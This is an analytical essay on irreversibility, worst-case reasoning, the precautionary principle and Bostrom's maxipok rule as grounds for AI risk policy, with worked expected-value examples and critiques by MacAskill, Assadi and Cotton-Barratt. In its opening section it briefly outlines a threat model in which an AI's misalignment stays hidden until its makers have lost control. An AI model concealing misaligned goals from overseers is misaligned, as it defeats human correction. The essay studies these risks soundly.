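# Irreversibility and the maxipok rule as grounds for focusing on the worst AI outcomes

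## The argument from irreversibility and the terms it uses

The argument from irreversibility is that outcomes nobody could later undo should shape artificial intelligence (AI) policy now, even if they are unlikely, because a society that suffered one would not get a second chance. Human extinction is the usual example, and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems is another. Similar reasoning has a longer history in environmental law and security policy, and several objections to it come from disputes over drinking water, terrorism and war.

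In premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some outcomes of AI development would be irreversible: nobody could feasibly undo them later.
2. Societies correct their errors by learning from them and trying again, and an irreversible error leaves no chance to try again.
3. Therefore policy should start from the worst possible outcome and not from the likeliest one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he wrote that threats to humanity's survival have features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. Ordinary risk management is mostly reactive. After an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators find the fault and engineers change the design. This approach works only if people are left who can still make changes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies the point to AI. It says that after an existential catastrophe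 humanity could not learn from the mistake and build better safeguards, which leads some researchers to argue for prioritising low-probability, high-impact scenarios alongside present harms.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because although nobody can learn from an extinction afterwards, people can learn a good deal before one from tests, near misses and smaller failures. The argument therefore also needs the claim that these will not give usable warning, and at least one well-known version includes it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, as a tree of sub-claims, with two under irreversibility. The first is that the first lethal failure is final. The second is that misalignment (an AI system's having goals its makers did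 not intend) stays hidden until the makers have already lost control, so no usable warning arrives. Someone who expects usable warnings can accept that extinction is final and still think that AI can be made safe mostly by trial and error.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is even weaker, because premises 1 and 2 cover only how bad an error would be, not how likely it is or what we would have to give up to avoid it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* finds a related gap in the book's case for an international treaty against building superintelligence. It says the case also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now, and that the book argues both points far less fully.

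### Three conclusions that people run together

"Start from the worst" can mean at least three things:

- **(a) Extra weight.** Irreversible outcomes deserve extra weight in an ordinary calculation of costs, benefits and probabilities.
- **(b) Priority.** Preventing them deserves priority over other aims.
- **(c) Possibility is enough.** The mere possibility of such an outcome is sufficient reason to act, whatever its probability.

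These differ greatly in what they would require of a policymaker, and people often switch between them in public argument without saying so. *Address concerns over potential AI threats*, a September 2026 editorial in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, is a typical example. It cites a researcher's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, which could be used to support (a). It then calls it reckless to wait for unambiguous proof of disaster, and demands an immediate halt to self-improving AI models until governments have addressed the concerns. A 10% chance of extinction might well justify a halt, but that justification would depend on the estimate, and a reader who thought the true figure was one in a million would need a different argument.

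Of the three conclusions that irreversibility might support, (a) is hard to deny, and most of the dispute is about (b) and (c).

### Existential catastrophe and expected value

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, and an existential risk is the risk of such a catastrophe. The definition follows Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which distinguishes four classes of catastrophe: extinction, permanent stagnation before technological maturity, a mature civilisation with a flaw that can't be fixed, and a mature civilisation that later ruins its prospects. Bostrom used "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, so our species evolving into something else would not in itself count as a catastrophe.

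Because this definition includes permanence, anyone who calls an AI outcome an existential catastrophe is asserting premise 1 and needs to argue for it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this explicit by calculating the chance of reaching a permanent endpoint through a catastrophe as the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the endpoint follows if the catastrophe happens. If a disaster has a 10% chance of occurring and one such disaster in five would be unrecoverable, the existential risk by that route is 2%. Permanent endpoints that arrive without any such disaster need a separate term.

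Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a developer can launch a system or hold it back. Launching brings a gain of 100 units with 99% probability and an irreversible loss of 5,000 with 1% probability, while holding back brings a sure gain of 40:

Launch: (0.99 × 100) + (0.01 × −5,000) = 99 − 50 = 49  
Hold back: 1 × 40 = 40

Launching wins, narrowly. The figures are invented, but they show how the three conclusions come apart.

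To start with (a), if the developer could have repaired half of the damage afterwards, the loss would have been 2,500 and launching would have scored 74. Irreversibility therefore lowers the value of launching by 25 units, and the ordinary sum already includes this reduction. The reduction doesn't change the decision in this example, but it would at a 2% chance of disaster, where launching would score −2 and the developer should hold back.

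In the strictest form of (b), the developer compares the chances of catastrophe before looking at the gains, and so holds back, because holding back carries no such chance. Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, sets the same kind of priority, though he offered it only as a rule of thumb. He based it on the size of the loss. If the loss were five million instead of 5,000, launching would score about −50,000, and no ordinary gain could outweigh the risk. The size of the loss matters more here than its permanence. A smashed vase is also a permanent loss, but nobody thinks protecting vases should take priority over other aims.

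Conclusion (c) rules out launching even when the chance of disaster is one in a billion and the expected value of launching is just under 100. It also fails when both options risk catastrophe. If the risk is 2% for holding back and 1% for launching, a developer who follows (b) launches, but one who follows (c) has a sufficient reason against each option and no basis for choosing between them.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and bounded uncertainty

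The 1% in the example was made up, and for advanced AI there is no record of past cases from which to estimate a real figure. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that this situation differs in kind from ordinary risk. Under risk, people can name the outcomes and give each a probability, as with a fair die. Under Knightian uncertainty, they can name the outcomes but assign no probabilities, as with a draw from an urn whose mix of blue and green balls is unknown. Under bounded uncertainty, they know only that a probability lies within a range, as when between 10 and 20 of the urn's 100 balls are blue.

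A range of probabilities is sometimes enough to choose between launching and holding back. If the chance of disaster in the example is between 0.1% and 1%, launching scores between 94.9 and 49, which beats holding back throughout the range. If the chance is between 0.5% and 5%, launching scores between 74.5 and −155, so either option could score higher. The two options tie at a probability of about 1.2%, so a range is enough only if it lies entirely above or below that figure.

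It is not obvious which of these situations AI presents. The estimate in The Standard's editorial came from Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic. In the same month, the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of losing control over the next few decades at "way above 50%" if the race to build superintelligence continues unfettered, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. These estimates cover different events over different periods, so they do not form a range. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, made statements on both sides of Knight's distinction in one interview. He said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and added that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts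 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Hinton is not necessarily contradicting himself. Bostrom uses probability in an epistemic sense, as the confidence an ideally reasonable observer should have given the available evidence. In that sense, a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, even if you have no statistics on caves. Bostrom adds that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify. That seems right, although such a risk could still be small.

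If a considered estimate such as Hinton's 10% is good enough to act on, people can do the ordinary calculation, and conclusion (a) may be all they need. If the figure only reflects how worried Hinton feels, they cannot do the calculation, and the case for some other rule becomes stronger. One candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

### Possibilistic reasoning and its critics

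Possibilistic reasoning starts from what could happen rather than from how likely it is. In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) defended it as a neglected way of thinking that "emphasizes consequences over probabilities". For example, a possibilist asks what happens if a nuclear plant melts down, while a probabilist asks how likely a meltdown is.

Clarke's position is milder than the slogan. In an interview about the book, he described possibilistic thinking as a way to balance probabilistic thinking, and his later article *Possibilistic thinking* (2008) proposes a method that highlights consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood". He wants such a method because large disasters are too rare and irregular to give a meaningful statistical distribution. His everyday examples also support less than they seem to. Air passengers know what happens when an aircraft gets into serious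 trouble at thirty thousand feet, but they board anyway because they know how seldom it happens. People buy life insurance against an unlikely death, but insurers base the price on death rates, and most people would decline at a hundred times that price. In both cases, people consider the worst outcome and its probability still helps determine their decision, as conclusion (a) states.

The main critic of the stronger habit is another sociologist, Frank Furedi (2009), in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*. He argues that people who ask what can possibly go wrong soon treat the answer as likely, and then treat missing evidence as a reason to act quickly. His most telling example is the invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush argued in 2002 that America could not wait for final proof of the threat, since the proof might come as a mushroom cloud. Furedi reads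 this as precautionary logic transferred from the environment to security, and he points out that the result was far from cautious. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking*, makes the complaint in terms closer to decision theory. He says worst-case thinkers imagine the worst outcome and act as if it were certain, so they work through only half of the cost-benefit equation.

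Furedi's evidence is limited, because much of his article diagnoses a cultural mood, and a bad war does not show that every argument of the same form is bad. The war does show that conclusion (c) places almost no limit on what people may do in its name, since supporters of an invasion and supporters of a ban can both claim to be preventing the worst.

### The precautionary principle, weak and strong

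The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write such reasoning into law, and its versions differ about as much as (a) and (c) do.

The standard weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", it bars governments from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This removes one excuse for delay, but costs still matter because the principle covers only cost-effective measures. It does not require governments to base their plans on the worst case.

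The strong form forbids an activity until somebody has shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, traces it to the World Charter for Nature of 1982, under which activities should not proceed while people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists issued in 1998, adds that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof. Sunstein observes that the strong form, unlike the weak one, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. If the strong form also covers reversible harms, irreversibility is not what justifies it, and someone arguing about AI needs another premise to move from "we could never undo this" to "nobody may proceed until it is proven safe". Even the strong form, as Sunstein reads it, requires some minimum of scientific plausibility, so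 it is slightly weaker than (c).

Sunstein has no objection to the weak form, but he argues that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction. One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might cause more than 100 deaths a year. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Expensive regulation may itself cause deaths by making people poorer. On a low-end estimate of one death for every $7 million, spending $200 million would lead to perhaps 30 deaths. Sunstein accepts that researchers dispute this link, but his argument only requires that the link be possible, because a rule against possible harms would then forbid both the strict limit and the lax one.

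A defender can answer that extinction is far worse than anything regulation could cause. That may well be correct, but the defender is then comparing the sizes and chances of losses on both sides, which the strong form of the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

A reader who has to judge an argument from irreversibility can take it in this order:

1. Identify the rule in use: extra weight, priority, or possibility alone.
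2. Check that the outcome really is irreversible.
3. Price the option of waiting, including its option value (what it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known).
4. Decide what to do where probabilities are missing.
5. Set a lower limit on the probabilities that count.
6. Weigh the irreversible losses on the other side.

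## What the maxipok rule says and what it assumes

"Maxipok" is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", meaning one with no existential catastrophe. It is the best-known rule for putting the prevention of such catastrophes ahead of other aims. The argument for it is short and mostly arithmetic.

### How Bostrom derives the rule

Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing the last 1% might prevent almost all of human history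 from happening.

Bostrom then puts a number on that loss. Suppose that Earth can sustain a billion people at a time for a billion years, and that a life lasts about a hundred years:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years = 10¹⁸ years of life  
10¹⁸ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

He considers this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both would raise it to roughly 10⁵² lives.

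The next step is to multiply the number of lives by a small reduction in risk. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million:

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ lives = 10⁸ lives

Making existential catastrophe less likely by that tiny amount would therefore be worth as much as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he offers them maxipok as a guide.

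Bostrom says the calculation assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. A reader who thinks that only people already alive matter would reject the last assumption and value the same reduction in risk at about 80 lives, which is 10⁻⁸ of the roughly eight billion people now living. Bostrom adds that other moral outlooks also give reasons to prevent extinction, such as a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. But those reasons aren't quantified, so they don't show that preventing extinction outweighs nearly everything else, and he accepts that its priority may vary a good deal between moral theories.

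The calculation also makes an empirical assumption, that humanity would have all of the 10¹⁶ lives it could have if it avoided this one catastrophe. If existential risk instead stayed at 10% per century indefinitely, humanity would last about ten more centuries on average. At a billion lives per century, that makes 10¹⁰ lives, and cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth about 100 lives instead of a hundred million.

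Bostrom acknowledges that the calculation needs an estimate of how things go afterwards, and he gives reasons to expect them to go well. Once humanity has self-sustaining settlements in space, no disaster on a single planet could kill everyone, and a technologically mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. These are sensible guesses, but most of the hundred million lives in the calculation depend on them.

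Bostrom writes that maxipok is at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", because there are clearly other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He meant it to help altruists set priorities, since altruism is scarce and people easily direct it to projects that feel good but achieve little. An argument that treats maxipok as a binding principle for governments or companies therefore needs more support than his derivation provides.

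### A rule about probabilities

Someone who follows maxipok ranks options by the probability that no existential catastrophe happens. They need an estimate of that probability for every option, including doing nothing. Suppose the probability is 90% as things stand, a treaty would raise it to 91% and a research programme would raise it to 93%. They would choose the research programme, even if the treaty deals with the more frightening scenario. The probability covers all existential risks together, so a treaty that cut the risk from AI by two percentage points but raised the risk from engineered pandemics by three would count as harmful.

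The size of a catastrophe determines how much each percentage point of risk reduction is worth, but not how much an action reduces the risk. That effect is hard to estimate even in Bostrom's own examples. He argues that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives themselves. On the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, a billion lives are worth a change in risk of 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 10⁻⁷, or one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate a policy's effect on human survival that precisely, and in most cases nobody could even say whether the effect is good or bad. It seems best to apply the rule only to actions whose effect on the risk is large enough to debate.

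The most drastic proposal in Bostrom's 2002 paper, pre-emptive strikes on sovereign states as a last resort, also depends on probability. He imagined a state that refuses to regulate a technology that would let hate groups, and eventually lone individuals, destroy the biosphere. He thought other states would then have a responsibility to intervene, using no more force than necessary. But he specified that failing to act would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability", so his proposal does not follow from the mere possibility of disaster. The supporters of the Iraq war whom Furedi criticised had asked people to act before anyone could judge that disaster was highly probable.

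Bostrom also distinguished maxipok from maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. He objected to maximin because nobody can completely eliminate existential risk. For all anyone knows, a vacuum phase transition (a change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached) began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and is about to arrive. Extinction is therefore the worst possible outcome of every option, so maximin favours whichever option would be most enjoyable if extinction were about to happen.

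Suppose people can spend a year either on safety research, which gives humanity a 99% chance of survival, or on partying, which gives it a 90% chance. The worst outcome in both cases is extinction, after a year of hard work or a year of parties. Maximin compares only these worst outcomes, so it favors partying. Under maxipok, the research is the better choice because only the probability of survival matters.

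A defender of maximin could answer Bostrom's example by limiting the rule to realistic outcomes, which would exclude the vacuum transition. This may well work, but deciding which outcomes are realistic takes at least a rough judgement of probability, so the restricted rule loses some of its appeal to people who distrust such judgements.

Maxipok divides all outcomes into two groups, existential catastrophes and everything else, and ignores differences within each group, so it does not single out the worst outcomes. Bostrom called it "a kind of satisficing rule" in 2002, meaning that it aims for a good enough outcome. Human extinction and a permanent future of mass suffering are both existential catastrophes, so they count the same, although the second could be far worse. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom grants that one existential catastrophe could even be beneficial if it pre-empted a worse one.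 Someone whose main fear is an AI future worse than extinction needs a different rule, or at least an additional one.

Under maxipok, a mediocre future and a wonderful one also count the same, as long as both avoid existential catastrophe. Most of the published criticism concerns this feature.

### Dichotomy

Treating all OK outcomes alike does little harm if they are nearly equal in value. This near-equality is part of Dichotomy, the assumption that almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value.

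In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) accepted that humanity's long-term future matters enormously, but denied that this makes reducing existential risk the best way to improve it. He used the term "trajectory changes" for actions that have a lasting effect on how the future unfolds. Preventing extinction is an extreme example, and writing the American constitution is a smaller one. Beckstead argued that Bostrom had compared existential risk reduction with speeding up progress and with ordinary good deeds, but not with other trajectory changes. Extinction would certainly be a bigger loss than slightly worse social norms, but the size of a problem is only a weak reason to work on it, because it leaves out how tractable the problem is and how many people are already working on it.

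Bostrom replied by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply under his post. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best" and gives no guidance. He also pointed out that being permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe. But he conceded that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into "very good ones and very bad ones". If they vary continuously, the concept is less useful, and people have to do "a more complicated calculation".

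William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, supplied such a calculation in January 2026. They compare any action x with a baseline action b, in which people simply waste the time or money they control. The symbols are:

- **V** is the value of the future.
- **Px** is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if people take action x, and **Pb** is the same probability under the baseline.
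- **Kx** is the expected value of the future if people take action x and no existential catastrophe happens, and **Kb** is the same quantity under the baseline.

If an existential catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of action x is Px × Kx, and the expected value of the baseline is Pb × Kb. The difference between them splits into two terms:

PxKx − PbKb = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

MacAskill and Assadi call (Px − Pb)Kb the existential impact, which is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. They call Px(Kx − Kb) the trajectory impact, which is the gain from making the future better if catastrophe doesn't happen. A follower of maxipok considers only the existential impact, which is safe if the trajectory impact is always negligible. Dichotomy supports this condition. If every surviving future has nearly the same high value, and nobody can change this, Kx is nearly equal to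 Kb and the trajectory impact is close to zero.

Because the formula assigns zero to every existential catastrophe, it does not distinguish extinction from something worse. It therefore corrects only one of the two ways in which maxipok lumps outcomes together.

### The Strong World Government case

In MacAskill and Assadi's main counterexample, Strong World Government, the existential impact and the trajectory impact conflict. Small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times.

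Take the baseline value Kb as V. Then Pb is 0.99, Px is 1 and Kx is 0.95V:

Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × V = +0.01V  
Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95V − V) = −0.05V  
Total: −0.04V

A follower of maxipok would form the world government because it raises the probability of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%, even though the world would lose 4% of the value of its future in expectation. The 5% loss is an invented figure, but the rule would fail for any permanent loss greater than 1%, because that outweighs the benefit of removing a 1% risk.

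By the same reasoning, an action that reduces existential risk but also damages the future is worth taking only if the proportion of the future's value lost is smaller than (Px − Pb) ÷ Px.

| Risk without the action | Risk with the action | Permanent loss that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |

So the rule is least reliable when the reduction in risk is small and the action does lasting harm. Permanent worldwide surveillance of advanced computing, for example, could be worth a sizeable permanent loss of freedom if it halved a 10% risk. If it only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, a permanent loss of a little over 1% of the future's value would be enough to make it a mistake, even though its supporters might make the same argument about extinction in both cases.

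Suppose instead that the world government has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroys almost everything of value, and otherwise does no damage. The expected value of forming it is still 0.95V. But the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so the probability of an OK outcome would fall from 99% to 95%, and a follower of maxipok would reject the government. The counterexample therefore needs a moderate loss that is close to certain, and Dichotomy implies that no such loss is possible.

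### Three defences of Dichotomy and their problems

One defence is convergence, the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time, as Bostrom suggested in his reply to Beckstead. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve perhaps 90%.

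An economic argument for this is based on how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose a person's satisfaction is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goals. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of y always adds about the same. For example, suppose f(x) is 100 × ln(x) and g(y) is 0.001 × y, so the person cares only slightly about morality. An extra unit of personal spending adds 100 ÷ x, which falls below the 0.001 added by a unit of moral spending once x passes 100,000. With a billion units to spend, this person would devote 99.99% of them to moral goals. If future people are extremely rich, even a weak desire to do good might therefore determine how they use nearly all their resources.

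MacAskill and Assadi reply that desires that never run out need not be good. Some people might want to live as long as possible, or to collect star systems as a hobby. Others might have mistaken moral goals, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their favoured god. They also imagine an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable and doesn't care, or who avoids moral arguments so that he won't change his mind.

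These examples count against convergence, but less clearly against Dichotomy. A galaxy of temples may be worth almost nothing compared with what people could have done with the galaxy. If so, it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition and belongs with the near-worthless futures. Refuting Dichotomy requires likely futures of middling value, and a dictator indifferent to morality could easily produce a future near the bottom of the range.

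Another defence is that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion happy and free people, no war and a restored natural world. Many people feel that this would have a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. On this view, value would rise with total wellbeing, but more and more slowly as it approached a ceiling. If value were the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of total wellbeing, for example, a total of 3 would give a value of 0.995 and a total of 6 would give 0.99999, so doubling wellbeing would add only about half a percent. If the ceiling is low enough, nearly every civilisation that survives will end up close to it.

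However, the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to reach, but high enough that we aren't already near it, or surviving would gain us little. Also, while it may be plausible that a utopia ten times as large is not much better, a hell ten times as large does seem many times worse. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, futures could range from excellent to appalling without clustering at two points.

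MacAskill and Assadi take this further. There are roughly 10²² star systems within reach, so a future that used all of them to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as a common-sense utopia is good. If the chance of that future were even slightly above one in 10²², human survival would be worse in expectation than extinction. This last step is less convincing than the simpler point about bad futures, because it relies on a minute chance of an enormous loss, and some people adopt a limit on value to escape that kind of reasoning.

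The defence MacAskill and Assadi take most seriously is what they call the extremity of the best. The best use of resources may produce thousands of times more value than almost any other use people are likely to choose. A civilisation that didn't devote itself to that use would then achieve next to nothing by comparison, even if its citizens were quite content.

The evidence MacAskill and Assadi discuss is mixed and mostly about human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one preliminary survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight tend to grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure works similarly. MacAskill and Assadi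 also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, with a neutral existence otherwise. Their intuition is that the guarantee is better, or at least that the choice is unclear. Anyone who prefers the guarantee presumably doesn't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their own best. But humans didn't evolve to be happy, and other kinds of minds might be capable of much better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given how little we can infer from this evidence about distant civilisations.

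They then offer two arguments against Dichotomy that would apply even if the best uses of resources were vastly better than the rest. The more important one is that different groups may divide the future's resources between them. If one group puts its share to the best possible use and the others waste theirs, the value of the future depends on the size of that group's share, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Such a division produces futures of intermediate value. It also means that people could influence the future by changing the early shares, and not only by improving the chance of survival, provided those shares persist.

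One participant in the online discussion of the article pointed out that the number of groups matters. A small change in the groups' shares could matter a great deal if there were only two or three, but with millions of independent groups, the good and bad ones might average out to about the same total whatever anyone did today. The main thing left to influence would then be whether humanity survived long enough to spread out, and something close to maxipok would be correct again.

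The other general argument against Dichotomy is based on uncertainty between theories. If we give equal credence to a theory on which every future is worth either 0 or 100 and a theory on which futures are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the chance of a future worth between 10 and 90 is 0.5 × 80% = 40%, which is too high for futures to divide sharply into the two extremes. A supporter of Dichotomy could answer that the 0-or-100 theory deserves more weight if the best futures are far better on that theory. MacAskill and Assadi object that there would always be a more extreme theory with still higher stakes, and by the same reasoning our decision would depend on that theory instead.

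### What the critique leaves standing

When MacAskill and Assadi (2026) posted *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the article, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that calling maxipok "false" is a kind of category mistake (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He argued that maxipok is a heuristic, which nobody expects to give the right answer every time, and that it should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might have used.

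Cotton-Barratt also objects that MacAskill and Assadi refute a sharpened version of the rule. They restate maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt says he might not have accepted this version even when he generally accepted maxipok. Defending it requires a very strong form of Dichotomy, which he finds implausible and doubts Bostrom would have endorsed.

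This is a fair point about interpretation, but it doesn't resolve the problem in the Strong World Government case. Someone who simply maximises the probability of an OK outcome, in Bostrom's original words, would still choose the world government and still lose 4%. The objection does show that one such case isn't enough reason to abandon a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt makes a related complaint, that the article proves better actions exist but doesn't give people a practical way to find them or show that looking for them would work better than following maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi do suggest some candidates, such as delaying the allocation of resources in space and keeping any single country or company from controlling advanced AI. They also propose a wider category of "grand challenges", which are events whose handling could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. People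 may not be able to estimate a change of 0.1% any more reliably than a change in the risk of extinction.

Cotton-Barratt's most substantive reply is that bad lock-ins may already count as existential catastrophes. He finds it intuitive that most permanent arrangements that move us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. If so, someone who follows maxipok would already be trying to prevent most of them, and cases like a permanent 5% loss would be rare. He admits that much depends on the word "most", and that an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a wasteful one would be an exception. He doesn't argue for the intuition, and MacAskill and Assadi's doubts about the extremity of the best apply to it as well.

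The reply also depends on where the line for an existential catastrophe falls. Bostrom counts a mature civilisation as "dismally" flawed only if it realises a small part of the possible value. One of the definitions that the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. A permanent loss of 95% qualifies on either definition and a loss of 5% qualifies on neither, but a loss of 50% is unclear. Wherever the line falls, a follower of maxipok will misjudge some losses. If a 50% loss counts as a catastrophe, they must treat it as being as bad as extinction, which is twice as bad, and if it doesn't, they must ignore it.

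Another participant in the forum discussion made a practical argument for keeping the rule anyway. Rival governments might agree not to do things that would end the world, because such an agreement doesn't commit them to any particular vision of the future. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. This counts in favour of maxipok as a basis for treaties, even if the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer.

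The critique seriously weakens maxipok as a strict priority, but much less as a rule of thumb. A safety test that delays a company by two months has no obvious effect on the value of civilisation in a million years, so its trajectory impact is probably negligible and the probability of catastrophe is a reasonable guide. A permanent global authority could affect that long-run value substantially, so anyone proposing one should estimate both terms of the formula.

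### Checking an argument that cites maxipok

Ranking actions on AI by maxipok requires an estimate of how much each action changes the probability of catastrophe. Many arguments that cite the rule include only the size of the catastrophe, or its probability if nobody acts, and neither is enough to rank the actions.

One way to reduce the risk from AI is to stop or slow its development. Another is to press on, hoping to learn how to prevent misalignment before less careful people build a badly aligned system. Supporters of both can say they are maximising the probability of an OK outcome, but at most one side can be right about a given decision. A reader commenting on the newsletter version of MacAskill and Assadi's *Against Maxipok* thought this was the rule's main problem.

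Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% without a pause. A pause would cut it to 6% if every major developer complied, but raise it to 12% if only the careful ones did, because the careless ones would take the lead. If q is the probability that everyone complies, the risk with a pause is 6q + 12(1 − q) = 12 − 6q percent, which is below 10% only when q exceeds one third. On these figures, someone who cites maxipok in favour of the pause has to argue that the chance of general compliance is better than one in three, and the permanence of extinction does not affect that chance.

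## Ord's case for putting unrecoverable outcomes first

Maxipok ranks actions by the probability of catastrophe, but it gives no guidance on what to do while the evidence for that probability is poor. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues that people should protect humanity anyway. The book covers all kinds of existential risk, including extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, and Ord thinks the largest risk comes from AI.

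Ord gives three independent arguments for putting unrecoverable outcomes first: that nobody can learn from a final failure, that wrongly neglecting the future is a worse mistake than wrongly protecting it, and that a generation unsure of its values should leave the big choices to later ones.

### No second chances

Ord writes that existential risks require "foresight rather than trial and error" because they allow no second chances. Bostrom made the same point in 2002 and concluded that people must be willing to act in advance and bear the costs. Ord concludes that humanity needs institutions that will prevent such a catastrophe from happening even once in its entire future.

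That is a very demanding goal. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. At 1 in 1,000 per century, that chance would be 99%, but the chance of surviving a thousand centuries would be only 37%.

Nobody will ever have accident figures for human extinction, so requiring them would block protection against every existential risk, however real. The argument does therefore show that people have to accept other kinds of evidence, such as experiments on weaker systems, expert judgement and near misses.

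Ord opens his book with a near miss from October 1962, when American warships were dropping depth charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of radio contact. Its captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the flotilla, their agreement would have been enough. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. Ord tells the story to show that humanity has relied on luck. The episode came to light only decades later, so hardly anyone could learn from it in the meantime.

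Covid-19 was a much more public warning. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews hoped that the pandemic would leave people better able to deal with future ones. Ord was disappointed when he looked back at it in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. Biosecurity experts had expected governments to overspend on protection for a while and then forget about it, but spending was weak from the start in Britain and weaker still in the United States. But scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected the first to take at least a couple of years. People did learn from a survivable disaster, but governments did less with the lesson than Ord had hoped, which supports his view that we shouldn't count on warnings to make us safe.

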